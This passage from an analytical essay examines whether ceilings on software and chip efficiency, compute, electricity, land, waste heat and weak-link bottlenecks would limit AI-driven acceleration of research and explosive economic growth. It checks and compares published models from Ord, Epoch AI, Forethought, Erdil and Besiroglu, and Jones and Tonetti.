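| Software efficiency (start = 1) | Months to reach it, no ceiling | Months, ceiling at 1,000 | Growth rate (start = 1), no ceiling | Growth rate, ceiling at 1,000 |
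|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 11 | 5.6 |
| 900 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 14 | 1.4 |

Even this low ceiling delays a hundredfold improvement by only about six days. After that the gap widens quickly, and at a 900-fold improvement the growth rate is a tenth of what it would be without a ceiling. A ceiling at five million, the low estimate for software, would not change any figure in the no-ceiling columns.

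With these values, progress would eventually become ten times as fast unless the ceiling was less than about 3,000 times the starting efficiency. A higher ceiling would determine where the acceleration ends but would not prevent it. This result depends on r being above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows from the beginning and software may never come near its ceiling.

As with an S-curve, the first year of such growth would not reveal the ceiling. Ord similarly argues that measurements over a limited range cannot prove that growth will run away, because the relationship between A and its growth may change later.

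### The time each round takes

Even with a ceiling, the end of the curve is implausible. With a ceiling of 10^12, software in this model would go from a thousandfold improvement to nearly a trillionfold in less than six weeks. Ord objects that the equation treats progress as continuous, whereas AI improves in rounds. Researchers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

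Ord illustrates why this matters with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the research behind Moore's law. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The fourth doubling would reach that limit, and speed would then double four times a year. After ten years, computers would be about 500 million times as fast as at the start, but their speed would still be finite.

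Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Any fixed minimum length for a round rules that out. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, while a constant percentage gain per round would produce exponential growth.

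Generation times vary widely. An AI system might redesign the tools and instructions around it in seconds, but Ord expects gains from that alone to run out quickly. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the light sources that print today's chips could take decades. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more. If every round took three months and doubled software efficiency, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year, and a gain of 9.7 orders of magnitude would take about eight years. More efficient training could shorten the rounds, and developers can improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch.

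Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI shortens each round of improvement, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off near a ceiling. He does not find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress each year.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may be limited too. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 for a day of research. If AI systems were as good as expert researchers, that would be equivalent to having 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. In the usual equation, doubling such a workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion as doubling a small team. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers have to divide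 the work into useful tasks and then combine the results. It still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

### Computing power, electricity and data

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, so limits on hardware can slow software progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analyzes this using the elasticity of substitution between research computing and thinking, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, scarce computing increasingly holds back progress. In the extreme case, where each experiment takes a fixed amount of both, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra computing.

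Which case applies depends largely on how big the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not sustain an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might improve those predictions. If it can't, limits on chips and electricity would restrict the software loop as well.

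Those limits could affect the largest training runs within a few years. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
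| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within a run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts. It would be 5,000 times as large as the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 but would draw only about 200 times the power, because it would use more efficient chips and numbers with fewer bits, and would last longer. Growing from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to that size would take a little over four years if training runs keep growing fourfold a year.

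The last constraint in the table is closest to a physical limit, because a large model has to perform many steps in sequence and each step takes some minimum time however many chips are used. The other constraints are limits on supply. Epoch AI estimated that a company willing to pay for new gas or solar power could get much more electricity in three to five years. Training runs may therefore grow more slowly around 2030 because power stations and factories take time to build, rather than because chips have reached the CMOS limit.

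Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Even if growth in training runs slowed, there would still be room for large gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a decade without a software feedback loop, in which training runs grow 10,000-fold before hitting their limits, training becomes 1,000 times more efficient, and computing power for running AI systems grows 10,000-fold. They multiply the three to measure AI research effort, which grows 100-billion-fold.

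### When several technologies improve together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between technologies. In the model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

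A singularity here means that output and other quantities grow to infinity, so the simulation must leave out any ceiling on them. The simulation is better evidence that technologies can reinforce one another than that runaway growth would actually occur in six years. It is also not independent of the other estimates, because Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 study of explosive growth, works at Forethought and co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

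Extending Ord's equation to two technologies shows how a ceiling on one could slow progress in the other. Suppose AI researchers work on both software and chip design, and progress in either increases their number. The ratios of λ to β for the two technologies then add up. If each ratio is 0.6, neither technology could sustain acceleration alone, but together they total 1.2, so growth speeds up. Once chips reach their ceiling, they stop contributing and the total falls back to 0.6. Software would keep improving, but ever more slowly, even if it were still many orders of magnitude below its own ceiling.

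The two orders of magnitude of improvement left in CMOS therefore matter most if software cannot sustain acceleration by itself. If software's ratio is above 1, as the central estimates suggest, and experiments do not need ever more computing power, reaching the CMOS limit would reduce the total possible gain but would not end the acceleration.

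## Whether technological limits would hold back growth of the whole economy

If an economy grew by 30 percent a year and better technology had to supply all of that growth, room for a twofold improvement would last 2.6 years and room for a hundredfold improvement would last 17.6 years. But output also grows when people build more machines of the same quality, which depends on energy, land, labour and how quickly factories can be built.

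### Better machines and more machines

Total output is the number of machines multiplied by what each one produces. If each machine improves by 1 percent a year, Murphy's rough figure for energy efficiency, the number of machines must rise by 28.7 percent in a year for output to grow by 30 percent. If improvement stopped, the number would have to rise by 30 percent. Reaching an efficiency limit would therefore make explosive growth only slightly harder, because the main difficulty is multiplying the machines that fast.

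A shortage of workers currently holds back growth of the whole economy. A builder who buys a second excavator, for example, also needs a second driver. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call labour unique because production depends on it but investment cannot increase it. If AI could do the work, investment could increase the supply of labour as it does the supply of machines.

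This view could also explain why growth has slowed since the 1960s. Vinding points out that the world economy grew by about 6 percent a year around 1965, has doubled three times since, and now grows by about 3 percent. Earlier doublings had brought faster growth, so he thinks the growth rate may have already peaked. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth slowed because population growth slowed. If they are right, the slowdown is weak evidence about how fast an economy that can manufacture its workers would grow.

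### Growth by investment alone

Erdil and Besiroglu test whether building more would be enough with no improvement in technology at all. They assume that output Y follows

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is the value of all other equipment and buildings, and A is the level of technology, which they hold fixed. They estimate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost $15,000 at 2023 prices, if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and AI software is as efficient as the brain. By their formula, each AI worker would then use another $6,400 of equipment and produce about $32,000 a year, or $1.50 for every dollar invested. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output, which is normal in Western countries, would grow by 30 percent a year.

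The hardware cost is too low because it uses the H100's "sparse" speed, which is twice its speed on ordinary calculations. Correcting this doubles the cost of a worker and raises the necessary investment to 32 percent of output, a share that some East Asian countries have exceeded. Chips have also become cheaper since 2023. But if the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, which some estimates allow, growth would not have been explosive at 2023 prices.

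A more serious problem is that the formula gives each AI worker only $6,400 of equipment. An American worker today has about $390,000 of buildings and machinery, about sixty times as much, and produces about $111,000 a year. The formula's figure is so low because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and machines. If AI workers needed as much equipment as people do, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow by only about 5 percent a year. Even if it invested all its output, it would grow by only 27 percent a year.

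In that case, machines would have to become cheaper or produce more. If AI-run factories worked around the clock and got three times as much from the same equipment, investing 37 percent of output would be enough, before accounting for wear. The argument that growth depends on improving technology is therefore partly right, but growth requires more output per dollar of equipment, which the efficiency limits of motors and power stations hardly restrict.

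### The threshold of 0.68

Research adds a feedback loop. In the equation for ideas, the ratio of λ to β is about 0.32 for the whole US economy, so doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Suppose output doubles and people then double their spending on research, machines and AI workers. If doubling the machines and workers raises output by a factor of 2^0.68, or about 1.6, the two gains together double output again, and growth stays steady. If it raises output by more than that, each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling, and growth accelerates.

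Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth could become explosive if returns to scale exceed 0.68. Returns are 1 if duplicating every factory doubles output, so growth could still become explosive even if fixed inputs such as land pulled returns somewhat below 1. They think measured returns are well above the threshold.

Samuel Hammond disputes this in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay against explosive growth. He expects the 0.32 figure to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, because research also has diminishing returns. The figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so he partly counts the same difficulty twice. But he is right that the figure may not hold far outside the range of past data. If it halved, the threshold would rise to 0.84, and if it fell to zero, the threshold would rise to 1.

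A ceiling on technology would eventually hold back growth of the whole economy, because growth could no longer lead to better technology that speeds up further growth. The economy could still grow at a high, steady rate if investment in more machines and AI workers paid well enough.

Hammond also warns that increasing returns in one industry may not produce increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may keep finding cheaper ways to make pizza, but people tire of pizza, and those discoveries don't help much with making hamburgers. This is a good objection to extrapolating from a fast-moving sector such as chips, but a weaker one to the 0.32 figure, which comes from data on the whole economy.

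### Energy, land and waste heat

Erdil and Besiroglu think it "very unlikely" (a 1 to 10 percent chance on their scale) that physical limits would block explosive growth this century, because those limits are far away. People use only about 0.01 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and physics would allow computers on Earth to perform 10^40 FLOP a year, enough to simulate 10^17 workers.

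That many workers would require computers far more energy-efficient than CMOS chips can be. At the CMOS limit for eight-bit numbers, 10^40 FLOP a year would take 2.6 × 10^17 watts, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But explosive growth would need far fewer workers. At 10^12 FLOP/J, Sharma's figure for AI hardware in use in 2026, an AI worker performing 10^15 FLOP per second would draw 1,000 watts. An average person's share of world energy use is about 2,400 watts, so an AI workforce as large as the human population would need about 40 percent of today's energy supply, even without better chips.

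Erdil and Besiroglu's paper gives inconsistent figures for human energy use as a share of sunlight. One is 0.01 percent, but a separate discussion of scarce inputs puts energy use at 4 × 10^13 watts and sunlight at 4.4 × 10^16 watts, which makes the share 0.09 percent. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives 633 exajoules a year for energy use and 5.47 million for sunlight, or 2.0 × 10^13 and 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Sunlight is therefore about 8,600 times human energy use, and the 0.01 percent figure is about right. The estimates in the scarce-inputs discussion are about twice as high for energy use and a quarter as high for sunlight, so they understate the room for growth about eightfold.

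Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and other built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for about a 67-fold expansion. They round this up to a hundredfold and say that it would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages only 26 percent a year, which is below the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, so the transition would have to be a little quicker. With the unrounded factor of 67, it could take no more than about 16 years.

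The table shows how long growth could continue before reaching such limits if resource use rose in proportion to output, with no gain in efficiency. The solar row assumes today's panel efficiency of 24 percent and average ground-level sunlight of 185 watts per square metre.

| Limit | Growth factor | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 33 | 118 | 13 |
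| Waste heat warms the Earth noticeably | 60 | 139 | 16 |
| Built-up areas cover all habitable land | 67 | 142 | 16 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 307 | 35 |
| Energy use equals the sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 | 1,030 | 117 |

All energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed more heat only by getting warmer. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They take that rate from the growth of AI's electricity use. AI used 1.5 percent of the world total in 2024, so applying its growth rate to all energy brings the date forward by decades. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry had to leave the Earth.

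Heat from energy use would cause problems well before it boiled the oceans. If people got 60 times as much energy as they use now from fuels or nuclear fusion, the heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or roughly two-thirds of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power mostly avoids this because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale desert does.

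Vinding recounts a similar calculation by Murphy for slow growth. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, it rises tenfold every century. Solar panels would then have to cover all land in less than 350 years and the whole planet in 400, and after 1,350 years people would need the sun's entire output. Fusion would not help for long, because any power source that kept pace would soon have to produce more power than the sun.

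At 30 percent annual growth, the same steps would take about 30, 35 and 117 years. Explosive growth would therefore have to be brief, but it could still multiply output more than a hundredfold before it ended. Vinding himself allows that growth could be much faster for a period before it falls to nearly zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu are more concerned about scarce inputs than about the laws of physics. Growth rates rose about 30-fold between the first farming societies and the twentieth century, before slow population growth held back further increases. From this record alone, they would put the chance of a new bottleneck at 40 percent. After looking at energy, land and capital in detail, they lower that estimate to between 10 and 33 percent. Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all of the tasks in the economy.

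### How fast factories could multiply

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how physical production might expand once AI can do most mental work. At first, AI would direct human workers, using phones or other sensors to advise each one. The post estimates that the best workers in a company are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, that top companies are about three times as productive as the average, and that office workers who lost their jobs might double the supply of manual labour. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly a tenfold increase in output, equal to 8.8 years of growth at 30 percent a year. The gap between companies is the largest factor, but some of it must come from better equipment or stronger brands, which advice cannot supply.

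Later, robots would build the factories that make more robots. Forethought estimates how fast this could happen by comparing American manufacturing's annual output, $2.6 trillion, with the $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings it uses. (The post has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake.) At that rate, factories could reproduce their equipment and buildings in about two years, and Forethought expects AI management to cut this to a year or less. As a check, Forethought considers a $100,000 humanoid robot whose work is worth $240,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly would lengthen the doubling time to about a year.

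Factories also depend on mines, power stations and roads, which produce less per dollar of equipment. The American economy's capital is worth about 3.5 times its yearly output, so replacing it would take about 3.5 years if people invested everything they produced. If AI made that capital two to four times as productive, as Forethought assumes for factories, replacing it would take roughly one to two years.

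Explosive growth requires output to double at least every 2.6 years, so the exact length of the first doubling matters. Forethought gives it as about a year in one passage and as "a few years" in another. Doubling every year is growth of 100 percent a year, while doubling every three years is 26 percent, just short of explosive. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but they could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole can't do.

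Forethought then asks how fast the doublings could eventually become. It estimates that 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as anyone has built. With today's panels, this would take an area equal to at least 70 percent of the Earth's land. Extending experience curves that far gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. The last is absurd and shows the danger of extrapolating a curve that has no floor. As a more cautious guide, the post uses animal populations, which can double in about six weeks for rats and in days for fruit flies. Growth of 30 percent a year is much slower than either.

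The post ends with the caveat that some kind of equipment could hold back everything else if it gets cheaper more slowly than robots do and nothing can replace it.

### Weak links

Economists have developed that caveat into the best argument that limits in a few places would slow the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI in a 2018 chapter that builds on the work of the economist William Baumol. Televisions have become cheap while childcare has become expensive, because manufacturing became more productive and childcare did not. As a result, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever does not improve, and growth comes to depend on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. The chapter concludes that growth could stay steady even with nearly complete automation, and that the same problem within research could prevent explosive growth in ideas.

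A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that making anything requires many tasks, with an input I for each task. Output is

Y = (average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is one third, ρ is −2. Every task starts with an input of 1, so output is also 1.

Suppose a fraction f of the tasks stays the same while the input to all the others becomes infinite. Because ρ is negative, the other tasks drop out of the average, leaving Y = f^(1/ρ). If f is 25 percent, output rises to 0.25^(−1/2), or 2. If people and machines can also move from the tasks that no longer need them to the remaining quarter, that quarter has four times the input, and output rises eightfold.

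A finite improvement comes surprisingly close to an infinite one, as the table shows for the same values.

| Improvement in three-quarters of tasks | Rise in output if nothing moves | Rise in output if workers and machines can move |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.51 | 1.63 |
| 10-fold | 1.97 | 3.79 |
| 100-fold | 2.00 | 6.58 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 8.00 |

If resources cannot move between tasks, a tenfold improvement is worth almost as much as a hundredfold one. Even a lot of room for improvement in chips would then add little to total output, because the tasks that cannot improve would already limit it.

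An eightfold rise would still be enough for explosive growth if it took less than eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point when discussing people's preference for human service, but in their section on unsafe AI they write that the same values could quite plausibly block explosive growth. Either could happen, depending on how long automation takes.

A technology near its efficiency limit is not necessarily a weak link, because in the formula a task holds back the economy only if its total input cannot grow. Factories can make more motors, for example, even if each motor can't become much more efficient. Tasks that only people can do, or that customers want people to do, are more likely to be weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) mentions comforting a patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building.

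### How strong the weak links are

Jones and Tonetti use the same formula with shares of income in place of shares of tasks. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If it became infinitely productive, output would rise by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They estimate that all the mental work people do makes up a third of the economy. If that work became infinitely productive, output would rise by about 19 percent with σ at 0.3, though they report 18 percent.

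In this calculation, the people who used to do the mental work are idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, output would rise by about 79 percent. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of 6 percent a year, much faster than today but far from explosive.

The result depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between labour and capital. They also cite other estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. If 10 percent of tasks could never improve, and workers and machines could move between tasks, output could rise 27-fold with σ at 0.3 and about 2,200-fold with σ at 0.7. Explosive growth could then last 12 or 13 years in the first case and nearly 30 in the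 second.

Computers offer some evidence that computing can't easily replace other inputs. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper. But those computers still needed people to decide what to do with them, and AI might take over whole tasks that no computer could do before.

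Much of past productivity growth has depended on machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. On their figures, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over.

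The estimate is fragile, as they partly admit. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, which they call their "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half the pace implied by ChatGPT's answers, the guaranteed advantage of machines shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation accounted for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February.

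Bottlenecks could slow research as well as production. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work from 2025, apparently by Benjamin Jones rather than Charles Jones judging by the citation in Jones and Tonetti, that applies Baumol's reasoning to the steps of the research process. If experiments are one of the slow steps, better chips would help only until experiments limited the pace of research.

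### Whether people would want so much more

Hammond doubts that demand could keep up with explosive growth. A rich person may own hundreds of cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Past a certain point, he argues, people compete for status or want more time with their families, which factories cannot supply. He adds that investment cannot make up for weak consumer demand indefinitely, because an economy that uses machines only to build more machines eventually ends up with empty cities and falling profits.

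That may be how explosive growth would end, but it is unlikely to prevent it from starting. If the population stayed the same, ten years of growth at 30 percent would raise average world income from about $13,000 a year to about $180,000, an amount that well-paid people in rich countries already earn and spend. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that giving everyone the standard of living of the wealthiest would multiply output by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

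Some people will insist on a human teacher or therapist, just as people still pay to watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5 to 10 percent of tasks. They have no survey or spending data to support that figure, which matters almost as much as σ in a weak-link model.

### What economists' forecasts assume about technology

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Both estimates depend on how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each, not on how close machines are to their limits.

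In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues much as it has in American business since 1950. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster, income becomes infinite around 2060, though only if machines eventually take over every task. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports growth of 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but argues for at least 30 percent because automation will happen sooner than they assume. Jones and Tonetti warn that their paper is a draft and its numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites much lower figures from an earlier version, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some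 time after 2100.

None of these simulations includes a ceiling on technology. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured, but that machines can improve forever. Growth stays low in their slower scenario because people, who improve slowly, still do some tasks. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, also includes complementary tasks and inputs that investment cannot increase. But it represents the relation between human and AI labour with a single constant, and omits regulations that might reserve some jobs for people.

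A few economists base their forecasts on the pace of technology. In a 2001 model described by Erdil and Besiroglu, Robin Hanson had the economy grow by 4.3 percent a year until machines could do most jobs, and after that at about the rate computers were improving at the time, 40 percent a year. A plateau in computing would directly undermine that forecast. Hammond relies on the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that American productivity has risen by roughly the same amount each year, rather than the same percentage, with only one change of pace in 130 years, around 1930. If this pattern continued, AI would increase the yearly amount, but the percentage would still gradually fall.

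Vinding's first reason for doubting a growth explosion was that most economists do not expect one. The low forecasts cited here are based on slow automation and weak links, so they do not support his separate argument that machines are close to their physical limits.

Technological limits could still lower the forecasts. Even without any acceleration, machines in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario would become about seven times as productive at their tasks by 2075, and in the faster one about 30 times by 2060. Most of the energy technologies with known limits could not improve that much through efficiency alone. But productivity in the model means output per dollar of equipment, which also rises when equipment gets cheaper, as solar panels did. Whether machines could become 30 times as productive therefore depends mainly on how much cheaper they can get.
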